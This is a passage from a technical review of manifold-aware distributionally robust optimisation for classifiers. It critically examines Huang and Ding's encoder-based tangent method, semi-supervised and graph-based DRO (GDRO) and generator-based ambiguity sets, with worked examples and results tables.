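The error shrinks in proportion to the step length, but it always accumulates outwards. Returning to the nearest point of the circle after each step would remove it.

A Riemannian metric smoothly assigns a positive definite matrix to every point. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its short pieces, each measured with the local matrix, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. *A Review on Riemannian Metric Learning* (2025) warns that methods on curved spaces generally need more computation than those on flat ones.

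Some recent work derives such a metric from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. The model estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density, which tends to point towards the data. *Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (2026) uses the size of the score as a stand-in for distance from the manifold and assigns greater length to directions that leave the manifold. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) estimates the manifold's directions from the Jacobian of the score, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The first paper uses its metric to plan trajectories and the second to describe the geometry of diffusion models. Neither paper uses its metric to train a robust classifier.

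### Finding tangent directions with an encoder

Huang and Ding do train a classifier, and they take the tangent directions from the classifier's own network. Their uncertainty set contains only distributions on the manifold M, and the transport cost is the squared geodesic distance d_M². The dual has the usual form, except that the adversary must stay on M:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over q in M of [ℓ_θ(q, yᵢ) − λ d_M(q, xᵢ)²] }.

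(They write ν for the penalty λ and give the budget as a radius, which is √δ in this notation.) To increase this objective, the adversary needs the tangent directions at each point it visits. A neural network can supply these directions anywhere, whereas distances on a graph of the training examples would describe the manifold only at those examples.

The network has an encoder g, which turns an image x into a list of features, and a head, which classifies the image from those features. The Jacobian J(x) of the encoder gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. A short step of length h along vₖ changes the features by about hσₖ. Huang and Ding keep the directions whose singular value is at least a threshold τ₀ and treat them as tangent to the manifold.

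This works only if the encoder responds to moves along the manifold and ignores moves away from it. Training combines two terms to achieve this. The first is a contrastive loss, which uses two randomly altered copies x′ and x″ of each image, made for example by cropping or rotating it:

average over images of −log( exp(s(x′, x″)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x′, z)/τ) ).

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, τ is a constant, and z runs over the copies of all other images. The loss is low when the two copies of an image have similar features and copies of different images do not. The second term is 0.01 times the average sum of squared entries of J(x), which penalises sensitivity in every direction. Huang and Ding describe the two terms as players in a game, in which the encoder stays sensitive only where this is needed to keep the contrastive loss low.

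The circle shows why the second term is essential. Suppose one encoder returns the angle of a point, and another returns the angle plus 3(‖x‖ − 1). They agree everywhere on the circle, so any loss computed from the features of the data is the same for both. But at (1, 0) the first has gradient (0, 1), which is tangent to the circle, and the second has gradient (3, 1), which is 72 degrees away from the tangent. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes the same point about the internal activations of language models, where the part of a Jacobian that isn't tangent depends on how the model extends off the manifold. The penalty on squared entries is 1 for the first encoder and 10 for the second, so it favours the first.

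Training can also reduce the penalty in a less useful way, by shrinking all the features, because the cosine does not depend on the lengths of the feature vectors. This is possible unless the encoder normalises its output. Shrinking the features leaves the directions vₖ unchanged but lowers every singular value, which can reduce the number that pass the threshold. Huang and Ding report that the penalty reduced the average ratio of squared feature distance to squared pixel distance to 0.29 of its original value on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes. Adding training on blends of neighbouring images reduced it to about 0.1 of its original value on both. They interpret the lower ratio as better preservation of neighbourhoods, but halving every feature would also divide the ratio by four.

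### Which tangent directions survive

Cropping or rotating an image usually produces another realistic image, so these changes also move the image along the manifold. The contrastive loss trains the encoder to ignore them, so the leading singular vectors should cover only part of the tangent space. Huang and Ding intend this, and describe the part that is covered as the directions of semantic variation.

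*Representation Learning* (2012) describes earlier work in which Rifai and colleagues took tangent directions from contractive autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs with a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian. For images of digits, the leading directions looked like small shifts and rotations. For documents, they looked like swaps between words on the same theme. The researchers did not expect such changes to alter the class, and they used the directions in the Manifold Tangent Classifier.

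By contrast, Huang and Ding keep the directions that distinguish one image from another, and some of these probably lead towards images of a different class. Their adversary may therefore stay on the data manifold and still produce wrongly labelled examples, unless the budget keeps its perturbations small.

### Whether the directions are really tangent

Huang and Ding assume that their chosen directions lie in the true tangent space. Their main evidence on real images is that, on CIFAR-10, the five largest singular values make up over 95% of the total, a higher share than in networks trained without both terms. This shows that the encoder responds to few directions, but not that those directions are tangent. For example, the encoder with gradient (3, 1) at (1, 0) responds to only one direction there, and that direction is not tangent.

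Ordinary training gives weaker support to the assumption. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) explains that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only by adding combinations of that layer's inputs. Apart from the contribution of the random starting weights, the Jacobian's rows therefore lie in the flat space that the inputs span. If the data lie on a plane in three dimensions, this rules out a learned response to the third direction. But the points of a circle span the whole plane, so the network can still learn to respond to directions in the plane that leave the circle.

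A generator turns codes into images. A small change to the code moves the image along the set of possible outputs, so the directions in the generator's Jacobian are automatically tangent to that set. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) similarly proves that, for a flow map, which carries noise to data, multiplying a gradient by the transposed Jacobian removes everything normal to the manifold. An encoder, by contrast, maps images to features, so its tangent directions depend on training.

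Huang and Ding's most direct test is in two dimensions. They drew points from the parabola x₂ = −x₁² with a little noise, trained an encoder on them, and directed the adversary to move straight up. From seven starting points, the adversary approximately followed the curve when restricted to the encoder's leading direction, but left the curve when unrestricted. For images, they give only visual comparisons of tangent directions for CIFAR-10 photographs and a perturbed MNIST digit after 50 iterations.

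The projection may also matter less in practice than the parabola test suggests, because the researchers set the upward gradient in that test by hand. In a real network, the gradient comes from the loss through the encoder, so it is a sum of terms wₖσₖvₖ, where wₖ is how sensitive the loss is to the corresponding change in features. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of feature change, the terms with σₖ below τ₀ have a combined length of at most Kτ₀. Huang and Ding use this to prove that their projected gradient is within Kτ₀ of the correct one if the directions they keep are tangent.

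The same calculation shows that the projected gradient is within Kτ₀ of the unprojected gradient. If the threshold is low, the projection therefore removes almost nothing, and the regularised encoder has already steered the adversary. The projection can have a larger effect at a high threshold, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that its result is accurate. The paper doesn't give the threshold used in the experiments.

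### Measuring distance by the path walked

After a first stage that trains only the encoder, each round of the second stage moves an example as follows:

1. The adversary computes the gradient of the loss at the current input and keeps only its components along the leading singular vectors.
2. It adds a pull back towards the starting point, with a strength of 2λ times the length of the path so far.
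3. It takes a step in the resulting direction and adds the length of the step to the path length.

The trainer then updates the network on the moved input, keeping the contrastive and Jacobian terms in the loss. (The published formulas appear to reverse the signs of both the pull and these regularisation terms.) In the experiments, λ starts at 0.5, and the trainer adjusts it to the budget much as SenSR does, but using the average path length instead of the average cost.

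Step 2 should use the geodesic distance from the starting point, but this isn't available to the adversary. The path length is easy to record and, if the path stays on the manifold, is at least the geodesic distance, but it can be greater. An adversary that moves 0.6 along the circle and then 0.1 back has a path length of 0.7 but is only 0.5 from its starting point. The penalty is then too high, so the adversary stops too early. The paper does not explain how to estimate the direction of the pull, which should follow the geodesic back to the start.

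To limit the error, Huang and Ding assume that the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance along the manifold, and that λ is greater than L. (Their symbol for L is β.) With κ = (λ + L)/(λ − L), they state that the path length is at most

√κ · (√κ + √(κ − 1))²

times the geodesic distance to the adversary's optimal destination. Their main theorem concerns the average penalised loss, which is the average maximum in the dual above. It states that a classifier trained with the path length has an average penalised loss of at most

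κ² · (√κ + √(κ − 1))⁴

times the lowest possible value. For λ = 17L, κ is 18/16 = 1.125. The bracket (√κ + √(κ − 1)) is then √2, so the factor is 1.125² × 4 = 81/16, or about 5.06, which the paper rounds up to 5.1.

| Penalty λ | Bound on path length, relative to geodesic distance | Bound on penalised loss, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2L | 17.1 | 882 |
| 5L | 4.6 | 31 |
| 17L | 2.1 | 5.1 |
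| 100L | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A factor of 5.1 is a weak guarantee for a classifier. On a problem with ten classes, a network that assigns probability 0.1 to every class has a cross-entropy of 2.30 on every input, so no adversary can raise its loss. Unless the best possible penalised loss is below 0.45, the trained network can satisfy the theorem's bound and still do worse than this uniform guess. A larger λ improves the factor but also weakens the adversary.

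### Straight steps and a smooth loss

The theorem assumes the adversary moves along geodesics, but the experiments use straight steps, q + αv, where v is the direction from step 2 and α is the step size. Huang and Ding call this a retraction, but a retraction in the usual sense brings the point back to the manifold after each step. *Landing with the Score* (2025) points out that classical methods for optimising on a manifold need explicit formulas for such operations, which are not available when the manifold is known only through data. It proposes using the score of a diffusion model instead.

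Without a correction, the moved images drift as the points on the circle did. Huang and Ding save time by updating the tangent directions only every few iterations, which adds to the drift. If the ten steps of 0.1 used a new tangent only after every fifth step, they would amount to two steps of 0.5 and end 0.22 from the circle instead of 0.05. On a manifold that bends with radius R, moving a total distance T in straight stretches of length h causes a drift of about Th/(2R), so short perturbations may stay close enough to the manifold. Huang and Ding did not measure how far their images had drifted.

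The condition λ > L is harder to justify. It requires a finite L, but networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, t) for an input t, have kinks where their slope jumps. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommended smooth activations and proved that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Huang and Ding use ResNet-18, a standard image network that normally contains ReLUs. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) replaced the ReLUs in its ResNet-18 with softplus, a smooth approximation, to give the network a well-defined curvature. With the setting it used to imitate ReLU, a single unit's slope can change at a rate of up to 250.

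Huang and Ding never report L. Since λ starts at 0.5, L must be below 0.5 for the theorem to apply and below 0.03 for the factor of 5.1 to hold. The rule for updating λ does not keep it above L. Huang and Ding argue that the Jacobian penalty also reduces L, but their derivation replaces the encoder's second derivatives with products of first derivatives. This substitution can fail badly. For example, the slope of sin(100x)/100 never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing second derivatives at the training examples as an approximate check, which would be useful here.

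The proof has another problem on curved manifolds. It treats the loss minus λ times the squared geodesic distance as strongly concave, so that gradient ascent leads to a single maximum. This is impossible on a complete circle for any λ, because a point that moves past the far side gets closer to its starting position again. The circle with a gap avoids this problem but violates another of the paper's assumptions, that every geodesic can continue indefinitely. Neither problem affects short moves that stay away from the ends of the gap.

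### Tests with noise and attacks

Huang and Ding tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet-200 (100,000 small photographs in 200 classes) and BuS, a set of 2,405 breast ultrasound images of benign and malignant tumours. They repeated each experiment five times, but their tables include no measure of spread.

Huang and Ding first tested their method by adding Gaussian noise to the images. They compared it with ordinary training using dropout and weight penalties, Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein DRO with ordinary distance, DRO with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. They present the results only as curves, and conclude that their method is clearly more robust than the others, particularly at higher noise levels.

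This result is unlikely to come from learning to resist moves along the manifold. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so on a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.16% (5/3,072) of its expected squared length falls within any five directions. The Jacobian penalty is a better explanation because it reduces the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. For small noise of variance v in each pixel value, the expected squared change in the features is v times that sum.

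The second test used five attacks. FGSM takes one step that raises the loss, PGD takes many, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. JSMA changes the most influential pixels, and C&W searches for a small change that causes a mistake. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Best of three others" is the highest score among PGD-AT, TRADES and the unified method of Bui and colleagues. The last two columns show results for Huang and Ding's method with radii of 0.03 and 0.06.

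| Attack on CIFAR-10 (radius) | Ordinary-distance DRO | Best of three others | Manifold method, 0.03 | Manifold method, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.10 | 87.49 | 88.45 | 85.71 |
| FGSM (0.03) | 57.64 | 73.35 | 77.51 | 76.92 |
| FGSM (0.06) | 48.38 | 53.33 | 68.28 | 68.11 |
| PGD (0.03) | 39.37 | 47.65 | 48.28 | 49.32 |
| PGD (0.06) | 12.38 | 20.02 | 23.58 | 27.65 |
| JSMA (0.03) | 54.29 | 74.51 | 79.56 | 74.53 |
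| JSMA (0.06) | 40.01 | 67.41 | 74.47 | 73.90 |
| AutoAttack (0.03) | 41.38 | 45.85 | 47.73 | 45.28 |
| AutoAttack (0.06) | 11.11 | 14.78 | 14.34 | 15.89 |
| C&W | 46.38 | 55.85 | 57.73 | 55.91 |

The method's advantage over the best alternative is largest against FGSM, at 15 points, and is at most 2 points against AutoAttack. Its radii were 0.01 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100, and 0.005 and 0.01 on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet test did not include the method of Bui and colleagues.

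| Data set and attack (radius) | Ordinary-distance DRO | Best of the others | Manifold method, smaller radius | Manifold method, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 66.28 | 67.94 | 69.58 | 67.25 |
| FGSM (0.01) | 38.71 | 49.54 | 49.96 | 48.41 |
| FGSM (0.02) | 20.26 | 36.47 | 35.97 | 37.01 |
| PGD (0.01) | 41.36 | 45.59 | 46.42 | 46.21 |
| PGD (0.02) | 17.95 | 32.22 | 33.71 | 32.10 |
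| JSMA (0.01) | 34.15 | 47.71 | 49.24 | 38.91 |
| JSMA (0.02) | 28.27 | 39.53 | 45.72 | 33.64 |
| AutoAttack (0.01) | 20.38 | 44.85 | 47.52 | 41.74 |
| AutoAttack (0.02) | 9.69 | 15.01 | 15.14 | 15.87 |
| C&W | 20.38 | 29.85 | 28.93 | 26.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, none | 28.47 | 40.23 | 55.42 | 43.82 |
| PGD (0.01) | 8.37 | 15.26 | 15.18 | 17.62 |
| AutoAttack (0.01) | 6.13 | 12.38 | 10.73 | 13.48 |
| C&W | 9.81 | 16.32 | 13.34 | 17.26 |

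On Tiny-ImageNet, the smaller radius raised accuracy on unaltered images by 15 points over the best alternative but gave no advantage under attack. The larger radius improved every measure by 1 to 4 points.

Differences of a point or two are hard to trust here. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the collection, which includes improved versions of PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore be no higher than under PGD at the same radius. But it is higher for ordinary-distance DRO on CIFAR-10 (41.38% under AutoAttack, 39.37% under PGD) and for the manifold method on CIFAR-100 (47.52% and 46.42%). The PGD attack was probably too weak in these cases, or the attacks had different settings.

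The training radius is also puzzling. Its value, 0.03, matches some of the attack radii, but an attack that changes every pixel value by up to 0.03 can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 0.03 × √3,072, or 1.66. If the training radius limits the average path length, as the paper's formulas indicate, the adversary in training moved images only 0.03 on average, about a fiftieth as far. Such small moves are unlikely to account for much of the robustness.

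### How much the adversary contributes

An ablation compares the full method with a network that has only the contrastive and Jacobian terms and no adversary.

| Data set (radius for PGD and AutoAttack) | PGD: no adversary | Full method | AutoAttack: no adversary | Full method | C&W: no adversary | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.03) | 43.29 | 48.28 | 42.82 | 47.73 | 48.16 | 57.73 |
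| CIFAR-100 (0.01) | 24.71 | 46.42 | 28.69 | 47.52 | 20.17 | 28.93 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (0.01) | 7.07 | 15.47 | 7.83 | 11.64 | 10.14 | 14.73 |

Huang and Ding conclude that the regularised network is vulnerable without the adversary. This is true on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the network reached 42.82% under AutoAttack without ever training on a perturbed image. That is higher than ordinary-distance DRO (41.38%) and almost level with PGD-AT (43.05%), which suggests that much of the method's robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from the regularisation.

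The ablation shows that adding an adversary helps, but not that the adversary needs to follow the manifold. Testing that would require a run that keeps the contrastive and Jacobian terms but lets the adversary use ordinary distance without projecting its gradient. Blanchet and colleagues' 2017 experiments with a learned Λ omitted a similar comparison. It matters even more here because the projection may barely change the gradient of a well-regularised encoder.

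### Rare classes and running time

Huang and Ding also tried the method on versions of CIFAR in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. They combined their method with reweighting, which gives rare classes more weight in the loss, and with resampling, which shows examples from rare classes more often. DRO-LT is an earlier DRO method designed for such data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

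| Method | CIFAR-10, factor 100 | Factor 50 | Factor 10 | CIFAR-100, factor 100 | Factor 50 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 70.5 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 34.0 | 43.9 | 57.1 |
| Reweighting with manifold method | 74.5 | 76.9 | 86.7 | 46.7 | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| Resampling | 66.5 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 33.4 | 43.9 | 55.1 |
| Resampling with manifold method | 72.8 | 77.5 | 86.2 | 43.5 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
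| DRO-LT | 73.7 | 77.2 | 86.9 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 61.2 |

The gains over plain reweighting and resampling are large when the imbalance is severe, reaching 12.7 points on CIFAR-100. Realistic variations of existing images should help most in this setting, because the rarest classes have few images. The lead over DRO-LT is much smaller, at most 1.3 points, and DRO-LT does better on both data sets when the imbalance factor is 10.

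The extra geometry slows training. Over 200 passes through the data, the method took 1.43 to 1.52 times as long as ordinary-distance DRO. When Huang and Ding stopped each method after five passes without improvement in robust accuracy on validation data, the difference fell to 11 or 12%. The table compares the method's results with the best of the other four methods. The PGD radius was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on the other datasets.

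| Data set | Unaltered images: best other | Manifold method | PGD: best other | Manifold method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.79 | 88.21 | 49.64 | 52.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.32 | 68.17 | 47.20 | 49.54 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.37 | 41.36 | 14.92 | 14.80 |
| BuS | 78.29 | 81.74 | 68.53 | 69.48 |

The method gained 3.5 points on unaltered ultrasound images but only 1 point under attack. Early stopping raised its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 48.28% to 52.27%, a larger improvement than the method's lead over the best alternative in either experiment.

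## Confining the adversary to observed or generated points

Huang and Ding's adversary can drift off the manifold if its estimated tangent directions are wrong. A trainer can avoid estimating directions by specifying the points to which the adversary may move probability and assigning infinite transport cost to all others. These points can be observed inputs or the outputs of a generative model.

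### Unlabelled inputs as destinations

Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and each one shows a place where data occur. In *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Kang (2017) let the adversary move probability only to the labelled examples and the unlabelled inputs. They include each unlabelled input twice, once as a positive example and once as a negative one, because its label is unknown. With 30 labelled examples and 9,000 unlabelled inputs, the adversary has 18,030 possible destinations.

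A transport plan is then a finite table of numbers π(u, v), the probability that moves from labelled example v to destination u. For a given classifier, the adversary solves

maximise Σ π(u, v) ℓ(u)

subject to Σᵤ π(u, v) = 1/n for every v, Σ π(u, v) c(u, v) ≤ δ, and π(u, v) ≥ 0.

This is a linear program. Its dual is the usual one, except that the inner maximum runs over the list instead of over all inputs.

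Three points are enough to show how it works. Take the earlier training input at position 1, with a loss of 7u at position u, squared distance as the cost and a budget of 0.04, where the unrestricted adversary raised the loss from 7 to 8.4. Now suppose it can use only position 1 and two unlabelled inputs at 1.1 and 1.5. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities at the three points, it solves

maximise 7p₀ + 7.7p₁ + 10.5p₂

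subject to 0.01p₁ + 0.25p₂ ≤ 0.04 and p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, with none of them negative.

Moving all the probability to 1.1 has a transport cost of 0.01, which leaves 0.03 of the budget. Moving probability on from 1.1 to 1.5 adds 0.24 per unit, so the adversary can move an eighth of it. The solution is p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.875 and p₂ = 0.125, with a loss of 8.05. In the dual, λ is 11.67, the value at which 1.1 and 1.5 are equally attractive to the adversary. Without the input at 1.1, the adversary could move only 16% of the probability and the loss would be 7.56, so sparse data weaken this adversary.

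A finite list also rules out the degenerate worst cases that arise in logistic regression when the transport cost is plain distance. In those cases a vanishing amount of probability moves to infinity, but with a finite list the adversary can move it no further than the most distant input on the list.

Restricting the adversary to a list of points does not stop it from jumping over empty space. On the circle with a gap, example A is at the upper edge, and a straight-line adversary can push it over the axis at a cost of 0.010. If the adversary may land only on observed inputs, it has to move A to the other edge, where it can use an unlabelled input with a false positive label. That costs 0.040, which is four times as much but far less than the geodesic cost of 9.25. Blanchet and Kang consider it an advantage that their method needs no graph of the data, but they suggest that a graph could inform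 the cost so as to penalize moves away from the manifold.

They tested the method with logistic regression, averaging over 200 random splits of each data set. They also tried two existing semi-supervised methods. Entropy regularisation rewards confident predictions on unlabelled inputs, and self-training treats the classifier's own predictions as labels. The last column of the table repeats Blanchet and colleagues' results with a learned Λ and no unlabelled data. Both papers report the same L1 results and use the same numbers of labelled examples.

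| Data set | Test log-loss: L1 | Entropy regularisation | Self-training | Adversary restricted to the data | Learned Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.428 | 0.265 | 0.672 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| QSAR | 0.755 | 0.720 | 2.37 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| MAGIC | 0.610 | 4.28 | 8.03 | 0.561 | 0.571 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.910 | 1.98 | 4.81 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Spambase | 0.588 | 0.505 | 1.47 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

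The restricted adversary gave the lowest loss on all five problems and the best accuracy on four. It was at most 1.2 percentage points more accurate than entropy regularisation, so the very large differences in loss come mostly from overconfident mistakes by the other semi-supervised methods.

The losses in the last two columns never differ by more than 0.010, although one method used ordinary distance and up to 9,000 unlabelled inputs, and the other used a learned metric and no unlabelled inputs. The simplest explanation is that most of the improvement over L1 regression comes from something the two methods share, such as a well-tuned robust penalty, and that neither the unlabelled inputs nor the learned metric adds much. A comparison with an unrestricted adversary that used ordinary distance would have tested this. L1 regression is equivalent to training against such an adversary if the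 transport cost is the largest change in any one input variable, but Blanchet and Kang do not state which distance their tests used.

Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, also use unlabelled data to narrow the uncertainty set. They argue that an overly broad set leaves classifiers "unable to predict with any confidence", and derive a tighter guarantee on future performance than conventional robust training gives. They extend the method to active learning, in which the trainer chooses which inputs to label next.

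### Probability that flows along a graph

GDRO, the method in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), links each training example to its k nearest neighbours and lets probability move only along these links. Each example's input and label stay fixed and only its weight pᵢ changes, so the adversary creates no falsely labelled examples, but also no adversarial examples.

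The cost of changing one set of weights into another is the smallest total kinetic energy of a flow that does so. At each moment, a link contributes the squared speed of the flow along it, multiplied by the probability at the end where the flow starts. This has no simple formula, so Liu and colleagues follow the steepest ascent of

Σ pᵢℓᵢ − η Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and the second term, with a small η, rewards evenly spread weights. (Their symbol for η is β.) The weights then change at the rate

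dpᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ κᵢⱼ [(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) + η(log pⱼ − log pᵢ)],

where j runs over the neighbours of i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link and κᵢⱼ is the probability at the end where the flow starts. Probability moves towards neighbours with higher loss, and the η term moves some of it back towards neighbours with little weight. The trainer runs the flow in small steps up to a time T, then updates the classifier with the new weights.

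Moving probability only between linked examples protects against mislabelled ones. Suppose 100 examples each have a weight of 1%, and all have a loss of 1 except a mislabelled one with a loss of 5. If η is zero, probability flows only towards higher loss. If the mislabelled example has five links, its weight can rise only to 6%, because it can take the weight of its five neighbours but nothing flows into them from examples with the same loss. If it were linked to all the others, it would end up with all the weight. By contrast, a region in which the loss climbs gradually keeps drawing weight from further away.

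With a positive η, the protection is temporary. Liu and colleagues prove that on a fully connected graph with no limit on the distance, GDRO becomes DRO with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL-DRO), which ignores geometry. Any connected graph has the same end state, because the flow along a link stops only when ℓ − η log p is equal at both ends, which makes the final weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/η). With η = 1, the mislabelled example eventually gets 36% of the weight, however few links it has. The graph determines how quickly the weights approach this end state, so the remaining effect of the geometry depends on T.

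Liu and colleagues prove a convergence result for the uncertainty set containing all weights no further from the original ones than those the flow has reached at time t. They show that the flow misses less than a fraction exp(−Ct) of the possible increase in the objective within this set, where the constant C > 0 depends on the losses, η and the number of examples. A long run makes the approximation accurate, but it also brings the weights closer to those of KL-DRO. For the classifier, they prove that the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K over K updates, apart from an error left by the approximate worst case.

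They also say that GDRO resembles Wasserstein DRO restricted to the data when there are infinitely many examples, the graph is fully connected, link weights are based on distance, and η = 0.

### Tests on neglected groups

In the main simulation, five stable inputs determine the label, and a sixth, V, is only correlated with it. V rises with the label in 95% of the 10,000 training examples and falls as the label rises in the other 5%. Throughout the test data, V falls as the label rises, and the relationship is stronger than in that 5%. Liu and colleagues compared GDRO with ordinary training, Wasserstein DRO, KL-DRO and a version of DRO that reweights examples using the χ² divergence. The table gives prediction errors without label noise, and errors in the estimated coefficients both without noise and with noise in the labels of 20 examples.

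| Method | Majority group in training | Test group with V most reliably reversed | Coefficients | Coefficients with 20 noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.339 | 0.888 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.890 | 0.424 | 0.423 |
| χ²-DRO | 0.411 | 0.755 | 0.367 | 0.408 |
| KL-DRO | 0.370 | 0.724 | 0.319 | 0.391 |
| GDRO | 0.493 | 0.496 | 0.033 | 0.058 |

GDRO recovered the true coefficients almost exactly but had a larger error on the majority. Noise in only 0.2% of the labels erased much of the improvement from the other reweighting methods. Wasserstein DRO made no difference, which is unsurprising because moving inputs a short distance does not give the minority more weight.

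The other tests gave similar results. On coloured MNIST digits, like those in SAL's hardest test, GDRO reached 70% accuracy, compared with 42% for χ²-DRO, 34% for Wasserstein DRO, 29% for KL-DRO and 12% for ordinary training. Label noise limited the achievable accuracy to about 80%. On radar returns from the ionosphere, GDRO raised accuracy from 48% to 74% on the harder of two classes and from 95% to 96% on the easier one. The best alternatives reached 63% on the harder class.

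All these tests involve a group or class that ordinary training neglects, and the graph helps because the neglected examples lie near one another. None of the tests uses altered inputs, so GDRO's success supports reweighting data points along the graph but provides little evidence about attacks.

Some of the same researchers developed the idea further in *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). DRO often produces low-confidence predictions and poor estimates, and they identify excessive focus on noisy examples as a probable root cause. They use data geometry to reduce this focus. They also link their objective to the Helmholtz free energy of physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. The 2022 objective already has this form if we treat the loss as negative energy and η as temperature. The newer method again uses a gradient flow with a bounded error, and it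 outperformed conventional DRO in their experiments.

### False links and density-weighted distances

Any graph method depends on having the right links. On the circle with a gap, a single false link restored the shortcut. Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure in their simulation. The coefficient error was 0.033 with 5 neighbours per example and 0.036 with 20. With 100, the links began to join the two groups, and the error rose to 0.286, not much better than KL-DRO's.

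A density-weighted distance makes such links less attractive. It raises the length of each link to a power greater than 1 before adding up the lengths along a path, so one long link adds more to the total than several short ones that cover the same distance. If the examples on the circle are 0.05 apart, A can reach a negative example either by a false link of length 0.2 or by about 61 links around the data.

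| Power | Cost across the false link | Cost around the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary graph distance) | 0.2 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |

At a power of 3 the two routes have about the same cost, and at 4 the false link is no longer a shortcut. More data has a similar effect. At a power of 2, the route around the data has the lower cost once there are roughly 460 examples, rather than the 122 assumed here.

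The name comes from how the cost behaves as the sample grows. Links are longer where examples are scarce, and on a manifold of dimension m their typical length is proportional to the density raised to the power −1/m. When link lengths are raised to the power a, the cost per unit of path is therefore proportional to the density raised to the power −(a − 1)/m. On the circle with a = 2, the cost per unit of path is ten times higher in a stretch with a tenth of the usual density.

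A density-weighted distance also assigns a high transport cost to moves between real but unusual inputs. *Be Tangential to Manifold* criticises density-based metrics for pulling shortest paths towards the densest regions, where images tend to look over-smoothed. The criticism is about blending one generated image into another. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a robust classifier with a density-weighted distance as the transport cost.

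### Measuring distance through a generator

A graph has nothing between its nodes. A decoder fills in the spaces by turning a short list of numbers, the code z, into an input g(z), and the set of its possible outputs serves as an estimate of the manifold. If J is the Jacobian of g at z, a small change Δz in the code changes the output by about JΔz, whose squared length is

ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz.

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric. It assigns each change of code the length of the resulting change in the input.

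Ordinary distance between codes can misrepresent the distance between the decoded points. Suppose a decoder maps z to the point of the unit circle at angle z². Its pullback metric is 4z², so a code step of 0.1 moves the point about 0.1 along the circle from z = 0.5, but about 0.3 from z = 1.5. The shortest path under this metric has the correct arc length in both cases. Using the square of that length as the transport cost would approximate the squared geodesic cost among the decoder's outputs and make the cost infinite everywhere else.

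The pullback metric inherits the faults of the input metric it is built from. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, warn that pixel distance poorly reflects what people see, and that using it with a powerful generator can produce adversarial examples on the manifold. They replace pixel distance with distance between the internal features of vision models trained to resist attacks. If G is the resulting matrix on inputs, the pullback metric becomes JᵀGJ. They use this metric to find small, meaningful changes that would alter a classifier's decision, not to train a classifier.

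### An adversary that alters the generator

Two papers by Wen and Yang give up transport cost altogether. In Wen and Yang (2025), *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, the adversary adjusts the parameters φ of a diffusion model, and the uncertainty set contains the distributions P_φ that the model can produce while still fitting the training data well. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extend this to variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a random code and decode it again. The trainer solves

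min over θ of { max over φ with L_rec(φ) ≤ ε of the expected loss E_{P_φ}[ℓ_θ] }.

L_rec is the reconstruction loss. It measures how badly an autoencoder's decoder rebuilds training inputs from their codes, or how badly a diffusion model predicts the noise added to those inputs.

The connection with a divergence takes two steps. If P₀ is the data distribution and H(P₀) its entropy, then

KL(P₀ ‖ P_φ) = −E_{P₀}[log P_φ(x)] − H(P₀).

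Generators of this kind train by minimising an upper bound on the first term. The bound consists of L_rec(φ), a term R for the mismatch between the codes (or fully noised inputs) and the simple distribution from which the generator starts, and a constant. Therefore

KL(P₀ ‖ P_φ) ≤ L_rec(φ) + R + C,

where neither R nor C depends on φ, and C includes −H(P₀).

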